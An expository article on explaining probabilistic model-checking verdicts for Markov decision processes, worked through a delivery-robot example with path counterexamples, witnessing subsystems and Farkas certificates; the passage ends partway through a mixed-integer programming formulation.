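# Explaining probabilistic model-checking results for Markov decision processes

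## What a model checker's verdict says and what it leaves out

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do something, such as crash, deliver a message in time or run out of battery. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a requirement, for instance that the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.1. A program called the model checker then analyses every state of the model and returns a *verdict*, which consists of the probability and whether it is within the limit.

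*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, traces the first probabilistic model-checking algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify that randomised algorithms were correct. It surveys applications ranging from airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft to mobile robots in offices and care homes. In safety-critical engineering, technical standards define safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and engineers compare the computed figure with the level their product must meet. The best-known general-purpose tools are PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset.

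A verdict does not show where the probability comes from. A developer who learns that a robot crashes with probability 0.17 does not yet know which states, decisions or runs produced that probability, or what to change.

### States, actions and policies

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the usual model for a system that makes decisions under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and each state has one or more actions. For an action a in a state s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects what happens next.

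For example, suppose a delivery robot has five states: depot, corridor, hall, crash and done. It starts in the depot and has to deliver a parcel. Two of its actions have the same names as the states they are meant to reach, so action names appear in quotation marks.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| depot | "corridor" | corridor 0.8, hall 0.2 |
| depot | "hall" | hall 1 |
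| corridor | "fast" | crash 0.1, corridor again 0.5, done 0.4 |
| corridor | "slow" | crash 0.05, done 0.95 |
| hall | only one action | crash 0.05, done 0.95 |
| crash or done | none | the run is over |

A *policy* is a rule that picks the action in each state. Many papers call it a scheduler, strategy or controller. The policy under test picks "corridor" in the depot and "fast" in the corridor. Once the policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next, and the MDP becomes an *induced Markov chain*. For the policy under test, this chain no longer contains the actions "hall" and "slow", but it still contains the hall as a state because one in five attempts to enter the corridor ends there.

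A policy may also choose at random, or remember what has happened and, for example, try "fast" once before switching to "slow", so even five states allow infinitely many policies. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that some policy without memory or randomness always attains the highest probability of reaching a given set of states, and that the same holds for the lowest. The robot has only four such policies, because it has two choices in the depot and two in the corridor.

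### One equation per state

The *reachability probability* is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states. Here the target is the crash state. Write x(s) for the probability of reaching it from state s. In a Markov chain, x(s) is 1 if s is a target, 0 if no path leads from s to a target, and otherwise the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. That gives one linear equation per state, and the system has exactly one solution. For the policy under test:

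x(hall) = 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.05

x(corridor) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.5 · x(corridor) + 0.4 · 0

x(depot) = 0.8 · x(corridor) + 0.2 · x(hall)

The corridor's value appears on both sides of its equation because "fast" may leave the robot where it was. Subtracting 0.5 · x(corridor) from both sides gives 0.5 · x(corridor) = 0.1, so x(corridor) = 0.2. This is twice the crash probability of a single "fast" attempt, because half of all attempts leave the robot in the corridor to try again, and one in five of the rest end in a crash. The depot's value is then 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.17, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the policy fails.

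With the choices left open, the equations gain a maximum or a minimum. For the *maximal probability*, the highest that any policy can produce, each state takes the value of its worst action:

x(corridor) = max { 0.1 + 0.5 · x(corridor), 0.05 } = 0.2

x(depot) = max { 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.05, 0.05 } = 0.17

No policy for this robot is therefore worse than the one under test. The *minimal probability* comes from the same equations with min in place of max. Choosing "slow" lowers the corridor's value to 0.05, and both actions in the depot then lead to 0.05. Three of the four simple policies achieve this minimum; the exception combines "corridor" with "fast".

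| State | Policy under test | Minimal probability | Maximal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| corridor | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| hall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| crash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| done | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model checkers compute values for all states even when the engineer wants only the one for the initial state. These extra values are a modest form of explanation, but they need careful reading. Under the policy being tested, the corridor is more dangerous than the hall (0.2 versus 0.05). *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) instead defines the danger of a state as the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state from it, which is the risk that remains even under the safest behaviour. By that measure, the corridor and the hall are equally dangerous. Both comparisons are correct, so someone who reads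 that the corridor is dangerous needs to know which measure the writer used.

The equations with a maximum can also have more than one solution. Suppose the corridor had another action, "wait", which leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 1. Its equation would become x = max { 0.1 + 0.5 · x, 0.05, x }, and every number from 0.2 up to 1 satisfies that. The true probability is the smallest solution, 0.2, since waiting never causes a crash. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) traces such spurious solutions mostly to parts of a model in which a policy can stay forever. Any proof of a bound that relies on these equations has to account for the spurious solutions.

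Real models have thousands or millions of states, and the tools mostly compute approximate answers. The standard methods are linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration. Policy iteration improves a policy step by step until no better one exists. Value iteration starts from a rough guess and applies the equations repeatedly. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tools in competitions use variants of value iteration, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) attributes the method's popularity to its scalability and performance.

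For the robot, value iteration starts with 1 for the crash state and 0 everywhere else. The depot's value over the first five rounds is 0, 0.09, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16, and it keeps rising towards 0.17. A program that stopped after the second round would report 0.09 and pass a policy that fails. No serious tool would stop that early, but *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that early stopping does affect practical benchmarks, and proposes a variant with a guaranteed error bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on the Storm model checker by Volk, Heck and colleagues, shows how much the stopping rule can matter, using a children's board game. The players' best chance of winning is computed as 0.6314 at Storm's default precision of one in a million, but as 0.5815 when the precision is loosened to 0.1.

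### Four verdicts and the evidence for each

For an MDP, "the crash probability is too high" is ambiguous because it may concern one policy or all of them. In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) classify such statements by whether they concern all policies or some policy, and by whether they claim that the probability is at least or at most a given value. Each combination can be checked by comparing that value with the maximal or minimal probability. Four verdicts matter most in practice, including the one for a policy that has already been chosen.

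*A fixed policy breaks the limit.* In the robot example, the policy's value of 0.17 exceeds the limit of 0.1. This verdict applies only to the Markov chain induced by that policy. Other policies may be better, and three are in this example.

*Some policy breaks the limit* when the maximal probability exceeds 0.1. The model checker can return such a policy as proof, along with the probability. This verdict is the natural one when nobody knows how the choices will be made, for example when the actions represent an attacker's moves or the order in which parallel processes run.

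The statement "every policy respects the limit" is false for the robot at a limit of 0.1 and true at 0.2, because the robot's maximal crash probability is 0.17. With a limit of 0.2, whoever later designs the robot's policy can therefore choose freely.

*Every policy reaches the target with at least a given probability.* Here the target is the state done. Every policy of the robot ends in either crash or done, so the minimal probability of delivery is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, and the claim "every policy delivers with probability at least 0.8" holds. In this model, it is equivalent to the claim that every policy crashes with probability at most 0.2. The two claims are no longer equivalent once the "wait" action is added. A policy that enters the corridor and waits forever never crashes there, so the maximal crash probability remains 0.17 and the crash claim still holds. But this policy delivers only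 by way of the hall, with probability 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.19, so the delivery claim fails.

A lower bound for all policies can also mean that no policy meets a requirement. Every policy here reaches crash with probability at least 0.05. If a regulator limited the crash probability to 0.04, the engineers would have to change the robot or the building.

If an ordinary program must never enter a forbidden state, one run that enters it proves a violation, and the developer can replay that run step by step. The robot's requirement allows crashes as long as they are rare enough, so one crashing run doesn't prove a violation. The most probable way to crash is to go from the depot to the corridor and crash at the first "fast" attempt, with probability 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08. Han, Katoen and Damman call this most probable path the "strongest evidence" in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*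 (2009). Its probability is below the limit of 0.1, so a robot that could crash only in this way would meet the requirement.

No single run exceeds the limit of 0.1, but their total does. The robot may stay in the corridor once before it crashes (0.04), twice (0.02), three times (0.01), and so on without end. The runs that crash in the corridor add up to 0.16, and the run that crashes in the hall contributes the remaining 0.01. A *path counterexample*, a set of paths to the target whose total probability breaks the limit, needs only enough of these runs to pass 0.1. If the limit were 0.05, the most probable path would be enough on its own. If the requirement were that the probability be strictly below 0.17, no finite set of runs could refute it, because every finite sum is less than 0.17. Ábrahám and colleagues give a smaller example of this, a state that repeats itself with probability one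 half.

In an MDP, all the runs must also belong to the same policy. Crashing at the first attempt has probability 0.08 under "fast" and 0.04 under "slow". Their sum, 0.12, is above the limit but doesn't show a violation, because no policy takes both actions with certainty on its first visit to the corridor. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore define a counterexample for a model with choices as a policy together with a set of paths in the Markov chain it induces.

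Sets of paths are not useful evidence for a claim about every policy. Using them to show that every policy delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.8 would require a separate list for each policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states that offer a choice. Two other forms of evidence can handle such claims. A *witnessing subsystem* (called a critical subsystem in older papers) is a part of the model that by itself reaches the target with enough probability. Funke and colleagues prove that removing states and counting every path through them as a failure cannot raise the probability of reaching the target, so the full model reaches it with at least the subsystem's probability. A subsystem can therefore prove an "at least" bound but cannot directly prove an "at most" bound. A *certificate* is a list of numbers that lets an independent program confirm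 the verdict by checking simple conditions, and certificates exist for both kinds of bound.

| Verdict | Comparison behind it | Robot example | Explanations that can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed policy breaks the limit | probability in the induced Markov chain > limit | 0.17 > 0.1 | path counterexample; witnessing subsystem of the induced chain; certificate for a lower bound |
| Some policy breaks the limit | maximal probability > limit | 0.17 > 0.1 | a named policy with a path counterexample for it; witnessing subsystem; certificate for a lower bound on the maximum |
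| Every policy respects the limit | maximal probability ≤ limit | 0.17 ≤ 0.2 | certificate for an upper bound on the maximum; witnessing subsystem for the opposite outcome (done), if every policy is sure to end in one or the other |
| Every policy reaches the target with at least a given probability | minimal probability ≥ that value | delivery: 0.83 ≥ 0.8 | witnessing subsystem that keeps every action of the states in it; certificate for a lower bound on the minimum |

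Importance scores, shares of responsibility, causes and decision rules do not belong in the last column, because they presuppose the verdict and describe where it comes from. For example, it may be true and useful that the corridor matters more than the hall, but this does not imply that 0.17 exceeds 0.1. A change of policy, however, can prove something about the MDP itself. Replacing "fast" with "slow" gives a policy with a probability of 0.05, which proves that some policy respects the limit. This is what a developer most wants to know after a failure.

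### Who needs an explanation, and for what

In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) use terms from the theory of knowledge to describe what a verdict leaves out. Model checking yields "knowledge that" a system meets or violates its specification. A counterexample or certificate strengthens the justification for that belief, but in their view gives only a rudimentary understanding of why the system behaves as it does. They look to causes for a fuller understanding.

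In the robot example, finding the largest contribution to the crash probability is not enough to identify a faulty decision. The corridor accounts for 0.16 of the 0.17 probability, but the mistake could be either entering the corridor or hurrying once inside. Changing either decision alone lowers the crash probability to 0.05. Nothing in the model marks one of them as the mistake, so a procedure that names one relies on an additional principle. Which principle is suitable depends on what the person asking has to decide.

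The *model builder* has to decide whether to trust the model, since an alarming verdict may come from a wrong estimate. Suppose measurements showed that "fast" crashes with probability 0.05 per attempt instead of 0.1, and that the difference goes to successful deliveries. The corridor's value would fall to 0.1 and the depot's to 0.09, and the policy would pass. The board game in the tutorial by Volk and colleagues is just as sensitive. When they let each probability of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the players' best chance of winning ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961. Volk and colleagues observe that this variation matters far more than the players' strategy. A builder therefore needs to know which probabilities and transitions the verdict depends on most, in order to check those first.

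The *policy developer* accepts the model and has to decide what to change in the policy. Often no one wrote the policy by hand. As Gross and Spieker point out, a policy from deep reinforcement learning is a neural network whose internal computations people cannot interpret, so the developer cannot find the reason for a choice by reading the code. *COOL-MC* (2026) combines verification with methods for explaining the decisions of a learned policy that manages a stock of blood platelets. A model checker can also print a policy that it has computed itself, but this helps only partly because the list has an entry for every state, and even the board game for small children has about 22,500.

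The *overseer* has to decide whether the policy may operate, perhaps under restrictions, and when to stop it. This may be a safety assessor, a regulator or an operator on duty, and is usually someone who built neither the model nor the policy. The difference between the verdicts matters to overseers because sending the policy back for repair is reasonable if only that policy crashes too often, but pointless if every policy does. Overseers also have the most use for evidence that someone else can check, because they have no other reason to trust the developer's software.

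Baier and colleagues distinguish forward-looking analysis, which suits system design, from backward-looking analysis after something has happened. The 0.17 is a forward-looking number, an average over everything the robot might do. After an accident, the investigator has a single run to explain. If the robot was heading for the corridor but ended up in the hall and crashed there, the "fast" action, which accounts for 0.16 of the 0.17, did not contribute to the crash.

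## Listing the most probable paths to the target

A developer who wants to see how the robot crashes can ask for individual runs, starting with the most probable and continuing until their total probability exceeds the limit. Han and colleagues developed an algorithm for this by treating it as a shortest-path problem, like finding the shortest route through a network of roads.

### From probabilities to distances

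The algorithm takes the Markov chain of a fixed policy and gives each transition with probability p the length −log p. A certain transition has length 0, and less probable transitions are longer. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so the sum of its transition lengths is −log of the path's probability. The shortest path is therefore the most probable one.

The algorithm also ends every path at the first target state it reaches. No listed path is then the beginning of another, so no run can follow two of them to the end, and their probabilities can be added.

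For the robot under test, using natural logarithms, the transition from depot to corridor has length 0.223, the repeat of "fast" has length 0.693, and the crash in the corridor has length 2.303. The first crash path therefore has length 2.526, and each repeat adds 0.693.

| Rank | Path | Length | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot, corridor, crash | 2.526 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
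| 2 | depot, corridor (2 attempts), crash | 3.219 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | depot, corridor (3 attempts), crash | 3.912 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 4 | depot, corridor (4 attempts), crash | 4.605 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 5 | depot, hall, crash | 4.605 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 6 | depot, corridor (5 attempts), crash | 5.298 | 0.005 | 0.165 |

With a limit of 0.1, the search stops after two paths. With a limit of 0.15, it stops after five, because the probabilities of the first four add up to exactly 0.15, which does not exceed the limit.

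Listing paths from most to least probable gives the shortest possible list whose total probability exceeds the limit. If a set of k paths leaves out one of the k most probable, swapping in the missing path for one outside the top k raises the total or leaves it unchanged. The k most probable paths therefore have the highest total of any k paths, so if their total doesn't exceed the limit, no other set of k paths does.

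Dijkstra's algorithm finds the first path. Because the number of paths needed is unknown in advance, Han and colleagues find the rest with algorithms that can compute the next shortest path on request. The running time grows with the number of paths computed, and that number can be exponential in the number of states.

If the robot must not crash *within four moves*, the overall shortest path may have too many moves, so the search must also count moves. The problem remains easy. Adding a budget for a quantity that varies between transitions, such as energy, makes finding even the first path NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all instances efficiently.

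To show that an "at least" requirement is violated, we list paths that fail. If the robot had to deliver with probability at least 0.9, its actual probability of 0.83 would violate the requirement, and the evidence would be a set of failing paths whose total probability is above 0.1. The first two crash paths are again enough. With the "wait" action from the previous section, a failing path can also end in the corridor, at the point where the policy starts to wait forever.

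### When no finite list is enough

Han and colleagues prove that a violated "at most" requirement always has a counterexample made of finitely many paths. As paths are added, their total probability approaches a value strictly above the limit, so it must eventually pass the limit. The requirement "below 0.17", the exception from the previous section, has no finite counterexample because the robot's probability is exactly 0.17.

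Aljazzar and Leue (2009), in *Generation of Counterexamples for Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, deal with such cases by lowering the limit slightly. Replacing "below 0.17" with "at most 0.169" yields a list of nine paths for the robot. The list is adequate for debugging, as they say, but it proves only that the probability exceeds 0.169. A robot that crashed with probability 0.1695 would meet the original requirement and still have such a list.

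### Searching without building the whole model

To check whether *some* policy breaks the limit, the procedure above must first compute the worst policy, which requires processing every state. In one of Aljazzar and Leue's experiments, this preparation took 16 of 19 seconds. Their search algorithm, K\*, generates states only as it needs them and can use an estimate of the remaining distance to guide the search towards the target. They also run it directly on the MDP, without computing a policy.

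The search then finds paths that no single policy allows together, so it cannot simply add up their probabilities. In the robot's MDP, the most probable path is still the crash at the first "fast" attempt (0.08). The second is the crash in the hall after choosing "hall" in the depot (0.05). The next two are a crash under "slow" and a crash at the second "fast" attempt (0.04 each).

Two paths are compatible, meaning that one policy can allow both, if they first diverge at a random outcome but not if they first diverge at a choice of action. Aljazzar and Leue therefore store the paths in a tree that alternates between states and actions. An action's value is the sum of the values below it, since chance may lead to any of its outcomes. A state's value is the largest value among its actions, since the policy must pick one.

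With the four paths above, "fast" at the first visit to the corridor has value 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 and "slow" has 0.04, so the corridor gets 0.12. In the depot, "corridor" has the higher value, 0.12 compared with 0.05 for "hall". The value at the root of the tree now exceeds 0.1, so the search can stop. The two paths behind the value 0.12 form the counterexample, and the actions chosen on them describe a policy that allows both. A new path changes values only along its own branch, so each update takes little computation.

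How well the direct search works depends on how many choices the model contains. One test case was a protocol in which a device picks its own network address, and the target was picking an address already in use. In the largest version, the search found 68,202 paths before it had a counterexample with 60% of the total probability, and the counterexample used only 349 of them. The search also explored 379,791 states, although the worst policy can reach only 13,053. In most runs it needed about half the memory of the other methods, but it could take far longer, and it failed to cover 80% of the probability in 40 hours. On a file-transfer protocol with few choices, it was usually faster and used less memory. Aljazzar and Leue recommend it for large models with few choices, and recommend computing the policy first for small models or those with many choices. The same research group later built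 DiPro, a tool for directed search.

### How long the lists become

No search method helps if the list itself is enormous. In the file-transfer protocol, 5,588 paths covered just 1% of the total probability.

Damman (2008), in *Representing pctl Counterexamples*, counted paths for a protocol in which computers connected in a ring elect a leader. Each computer picks a random number, and the computer with the highest unique number wins. If no number is unique, they pick again. The target is a successful election, but the counting works as it would for a crash. With six computers and two numbers, the model has only 329 states.

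| Election succeeds in round | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.016 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 624 | 0.00024 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 32,448 | 0.0000038 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 1,687,296 | 0.00000006 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 87,739,392 | 0.0000000009 | 0.646 |

There are 64 ways to pick the numbers, and 52 of them produce no winner. Every additional round therefore multiplies the number of paths by 52 and divides the probability of each by 64. With ten computers, more than 20 trillion paths have a total probability below 0.1. Damman points out that somebody watching this total grow could easily conclude that it levels off around 0.1, when it actually tends to 1. Exceeding a limit of 0.5 would take 36 rounds and more than 10<sup>100</sup> paths.

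His second case is Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing that passes each message through randomly chosen members of a group. A sender counts as identified once a dishonest member has observed it twice. With five honest members, one dishonest member and three sessions, the total probability after 300,000 paths was only approaching the value that the model checker PRISM computed, and with four or five sessions it was still far from PRISM's value.

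### One expression for infinitely many paths

Most paths in these lists repeat the same steps a different number of times. Han and colleagues propose to write them as *regular expressions*, a notation in which a star means "any number of times, including none" and a vertical bar means "or". All crashes of the robot fit on one line:

depot (corridor corridor\* crash | hall crash)

The probability of an expression comes from multiplying the values of steps in sequence and adding the values of alternatives. A starred part with value v contributes 1/(1 − v), the sum of the infinite series 1 + v + v² + …. The corridor branch has the value 0.8 · 1/(1 − 0.5) · 0.1 = 0.16 and the hall branch has 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.01, for a total of exactly 0.17. The expression therefore shows that the requirement "below 0.17" is violated, which no finite list of paths can show.

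To build such an expression, the algorithm takes the most probable path and removes the states on it one at a time, labelling the remaining transitions with the parts of the expression that replace the removed states. It stops as soon as the branches found so far exceed the limit.

For the leader election with six computers and two numbers, the expression has 68 symbols. Merging states that behave identically, a standard reduction, leaves six symbols for any number of computers. The shorter expression describes a start, any number of failed rounds, a successful round and the election of a leader. For a small version of Crowds, merging reduces 77 states to 34. The resulting expression has a probability of 0.274, the same as the model checker's result, while the most probable single path has a probability of only 1/9. The expression describes paths in which a dishonest member observes the sender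 in one session and again in another, and honest members may handle the message any number of times before each observation.

The notation helps when loops cause the excess of paths, but if a model has many different routes and few loops, the expression is also long. Its length also depends on the order in which the algorithm removes the states, and no efficient method can guarantee an order that produces an expression close to the shortest possible length. The notation is also poorly suited to requirements that limit the number of steps, because a star allows any number of repetitions and the probability takes a lot of computation.

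### When the most probable path misleads

A more serious objection is that the ranking can put paths through a less likely branch first. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) describes a chain with two branches, both of which always reach the target eventually. The chain enters the left branch with probability 0.4 and leaves it quickly. It enters the right branch with probability 0.6 but usually repeats a state there many times, which spreads the 0.6 over many improbable paths. The six most probable paths all go left, with probabilities from 0.2 down to 0.00625, while the most probable path on the right has probability 0.006.

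Suppose the limit is 0.5. A developer who follows the ranking and repairs the left branch completely still has a system that fails with probability 0.6. Even the full list overrepresents the left branch. The shortest-path procedure produces a list of 26 paths, and the six on the left make up 78% of its probability, although the left branch accounts for only 40% of all failures.

One remedy is to rank groups of similar paths. The method starts from the *strongly connected components* of the chain, the largest sets of states in which every state can be reached from every other. A run can loop inside a component for any number of steps. The method replaces each component with direct transitions from its entrances to its exits, each with the total probability of getting from that entrance to that exit. The new chain has no loops, so it has finitely many paths to the target. Each path represents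 a group of original paths that differ only inside the components, and its probability is the total for the group. The shortest-path search then runs on this smaller chain. In the example, it returns the right branch first, with probability 0.6, and the left branch second, with probability 0.4.

Andrés and colleagues list five properties that make a group useful for debugging. Paths in the same group should give the developer similar information (similarity), and different groups should give different information (originality). More probable groups should show behaviour that is more likely to contain errors (accuracy). The probability of a group should be close to the limit (significance), and there should be finitely many groups (finiteness). Finiteness is easy to check, but the first three properties depend on what a developer finds informative. Andrés and colleagues argue for those three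 without testing them on developers.

Grouping the robot's paths gives two items, crashes in the corridor (probability 0.16) and crashes in the hall (0.01). The formal definition covers only components with at least two states, but the paper's own example also groups repeated visits to a single state, as the corridor requires. The first group alone exceeds the limits of 0.1 and 0.15, which took two and five separate paths without grouping. The paper represents each group by its most probable member, here depot, corridor, crash, because a path through the simplified chain may not exist in the original model.

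Aljazzar and Leue object that a component can be very large and may even include the whole model, which would make the counterexample useless for debugging. Andrés and colleagues anticipate this problem and argue that one group with probability 1 can still be more informative than a long list, since it suggests that the modeller forgot a transition leading away from the target. That may be true for a modelling mistake, but if a robot can drive back the way it came, all the places it can return to form a single component. A developer then learns only that the robot drives around and eventually crashes.

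*DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited (extended version)* (2025) removes the dependence on components. The engineer may choose any set of states that runs can leave, such as the rooms on one floor, and replace it with direct transitions. The engineer repeats this until the probability of a single path in the reduced chain exceeds the limit, then goes back through the steps to see which original paths it represents. Removing the robot's corridor, for example, creates a direct transition from depot to crash with probability 0.16, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. How meaningful the groups are now depends on which states the engineer chooses. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) extends the technique to models that attach costs or rewards to their transitions.

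### When to use a list of paths

A list of paths works well when a few distinct runs account for most of the probability and the limit is well below the computed value, as in the robot example with its limit of 0.1. A developer can replay both runs in a simulator, and a model builder may notice a step that could not happen in the real building.

The first path's probability helps estimate in advance whether the list will be manageable. This path is quick to compute, and no later path is more probable, so the list must contain more paths than the limit divided by the first path's probability. For the robot, 0.1/0.08 is 1.25, so the list needs at least two paths. In the election with ten computers, the most probable path has probability 1/1024, so a limit of 0.5 requires more than 512 paths. The actual number can be far higher, as it is in the election, but a large minimum is enough reason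 not to start listing paths.

If successive paths in the growing list differ only in how often they repeat a loop, a regular expression or a group can represent them in one line. Long stretches of equally probable paths suggest that the model contains states that could be merged. If the paths mostly combine the same few states in different orders, a witnessing subsystem is more compact because it contains each state only once. Readers who do not know the model's states may need a counterexample in structured language, with short sentences in a fixed form.

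Even a short list can mislead a reader who assumes it includes every way the system can fail. In both paths that refute the limit of 0.1, the robot crashes in the corridor, so they don't show that it can also crash in the hall.

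## Finding a small part of the model that is enough for the verdict

A witnessing subsystem replaces the list of paths with a set of states, and covers every path that stays within that set, however many times it repeats a loop. Building one means choosing a set of states that includes the initial state, keeping the transitions among them and to the target, and redirecting all others to a state that counts as not reaching the target. If the probability of reaching the target remains high enough, the chosen states establish the verdict without the rest of the model.

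Under the robot policy being tested, if we keep the depot and the corridor and drop the hall, the corridor's value stays at 0.2 because its equation doesn't include the hall's value. The robot still goes from the depot to the corridor with probability 0.8, but the 0.2 probability of going to the hall now counts as safe. The depot's value is therefore 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.16, which is above the limit of 0.1.

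| States kept (besides crash and done) | Crash probability | Limits it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| depot, hall | 0.01 | anything below 0.01 |
| depot, corridor | 0.16 | anything below 0.16 |
| depot, corridor, hall | 0.17 | anything below 0.17 |

With a limit of 0.15, the path list needed five entries, while the subsystem needs the same two states as before.

If the policy has not been fixed, a subsystem used to prove a claim about every policy must keep all the actions of each state it keeps. Otherwise, it could seem to prove a false claim. Deleting "fast" from the robot's model, for instance, would raise the minimal probability of delivery from 0.83 to 0.95. Funke and colleagues note that claims about *some* policy don't need this rule, since deleting actions cannot raise the maximum probability.

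### Numbers that prove a bound

Someone who receives a subsystem still has to compute its probability, which is the same kind of problem as checking the full model. Funke and colleagues therefore connect subsystems to *Farkas certificates*, whose conditions are linear inequalities.

Take a fixed policy and the claim that its crash probability is at least some value. The certificate gives each state s a number z(s), which must not exceed the weighted average of the next states' numbers, with crash counting as 1 and done as 0:

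z(s) ≤ P(s, crash) + Σ P(s, t) · z(t)

The sum runs over the states t in which the run continues. The numbers 0.16 for the depot, 0.2 for the corridor and 0 for the hall pass:

- depot: 0.16 ≤ 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.16
- corridor: 0.2 ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.2
- hall: 0 ≤ 0.05

The depot's number is above 0.1, so the policy breaks the limit. The certificate can use 0 for the hall, even though the true crash probability there is 0.05, because a certificate for a lower bound may underestimate.

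We can show that the inequalities suffice by replacing each z(t) on the right-hand side with its own upper bound and repeating this for n moves. The depot's number is then at most the probability of crashing within n moves, plus a remainder. The remainder is at most the largest number on the list times the probability that the run is still going after n moves. If every run eventually ends, the remainder goes to zero as n grows, so the depot's number cannot exceed the true crash probability.

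The argument fails if a run can go on forever. Suppose a policy enters the corridor and then takes the "wait" action from the first section. It can crash only in the hall, with probability 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.01. But the values 0.8 for the depot, 1 for the corridor and 0 for the hall satisfy every inequality, because the corridor's condition becomes 1 ≤ 1. The argument would then wrongly conclude that the crash probability is at least 0.8.

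Funke and colleagues therefore assume that under every policy, a run ends with probability 1 in either the target or a state that counts as failure. A standard preprocessing step can convert other models to this form by collapsing the parts where a policy could stay forever. According to *SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020), this step takes at most quadratic time in the size of the model's graph.

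### Certificates when the policy is open

For a claim about every policy, the inequality must hold for every action. The list 0.16, 0.2, 0 now fails because the depot's "hall" action would require 0.16 ≤ 0, and "slow" would require 0.2 ≤ 0.05. It should fail, because some policies crash with probability only 0.05. Giving 0.05 to all three states satisfies every inequality and proves that no policy crashes with probability below 0.05.

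For a claim about some policy, the certificate instead gives each *action* a number y(s, a), which can be read as the average number of times a run uses it. To show that the robot can exceed 0.1, set depot/"corridor" to 1, corridor/"fast" to 1.6, and the other actions to 0. The checks compare how often runs leave a state with how often they arrive:

- The robot leaves the depot once and starts there once.
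- It leaves the corridor 1.6 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 times and arrives there 1 · 0.8 = 0.8 times. Attempts that leave it in the corridor count as neither.
- It leaves the hall 0 times and arrives there 0.2 times.

Departures do not exceed arrivals, as required. Each use of "fast" crashes with probability 0.1, so the crash probability is at least 1.6 · 0.1 = 0.16. The non-zero entries also give the policy, which is to choose "corridor" and then "fast".

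The matrix A has one row per action and one column per state. In each row, the entry for the state where the action is taken is 1 minus the probability of staying there, and the entry for any other state is the negative of the probability of moving to it. The vector b holds each action's probability of moving directly to the target, and the vector δ is 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere.

| Claim about the probability | Certificate | Conditions | Robot example |
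|---|---|---|---|
| every policy: at least λ | one z per state | Az ≤ b and z(initial) ≥ λ | crash ≥ 0.05: depot, corridor and hall all 0.05 |
| every policy: at most λ | one z per state | Az ≥ b and z(initial) ≤ λ | crash ≤ 0.2: depot 0.17, corridor 0.2, hall 0.05 |
| some policy: at least λ | one y ≥ 0 per action | yA ≤ δ and yb ≥ λ | crash ≥ 0.1: depot/"corridor" 1, corridor/"fast" 1.6 |
| some policy: at most λ | one y ≥ 0 per action | yA ≥ δ and yb ≤ λ | crash ≤ 0.1: depot/"hall" 1, the hall's only action 1 |

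The first two rows come from the linear programs that define the minimal and maximal probabilities. The last two come from Farkas' lemma, a 1902 result about systems of linear inequalities. The lemma states that if a system has no solution, a second system has one, which proves that the first has none. Suppose the probability under some policy is below λ. Then the first row has no solution z, so by the lemma there are non-negative numbers y and a further number y\* with yA ≥ y\*δ and yb < y\*λ. Since yb cannot be negative, y\* must be positive, and dividing by it gives the conditions of the last row with a strict inequality.

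### Why a zero removes a state

The first certificate assigns 0 to the hall, so the depot's inequality counts every run that enters the hall as one that never crashes. The subsystem without the hall counts those runs the same way, so the numbers for the depot and the corridor are also a certificate for the subsystem. Conversely, the probabilities inside any subsystem, with a zero added for each missing state, form a certificate for the full model.

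In the other kind of certificate, a state can be removed if all its actions have the number 0. The hall had 0.2 arrivals and no departures, so the runs that enter it are not counted in the proof. This is harmless for an "at least" claim, which is the only kind that a subsystem can prove directly.

Funke and colleagues prove that this correspondence is exact for lower bounds on both the minimal and the maximal probability. Finding the smallest subsystem therefore means finding a non-negative certificate that is non-zero at as few states as possible. The certificates form a polytope, a bounded body with flat faces, and one of its corners always has the largest possible number of zeros. Trying every corner would work in principle, but it did not scale in the group's first experiments.

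### Searching for the smallest subsystem

*Mixed-integer linear programming* optimises a linear quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here each state gets a switch σ(s) that is either 0 or 1. For the policy under test and a limit of 0.1, the program is:

minimise σ(depot) + σ(corridor) + σ(hall)

subject to z(depot) ≥ 0.1, 0 ≤ z(s) ≤ σ(s) for each state, and the certificate's inequalities

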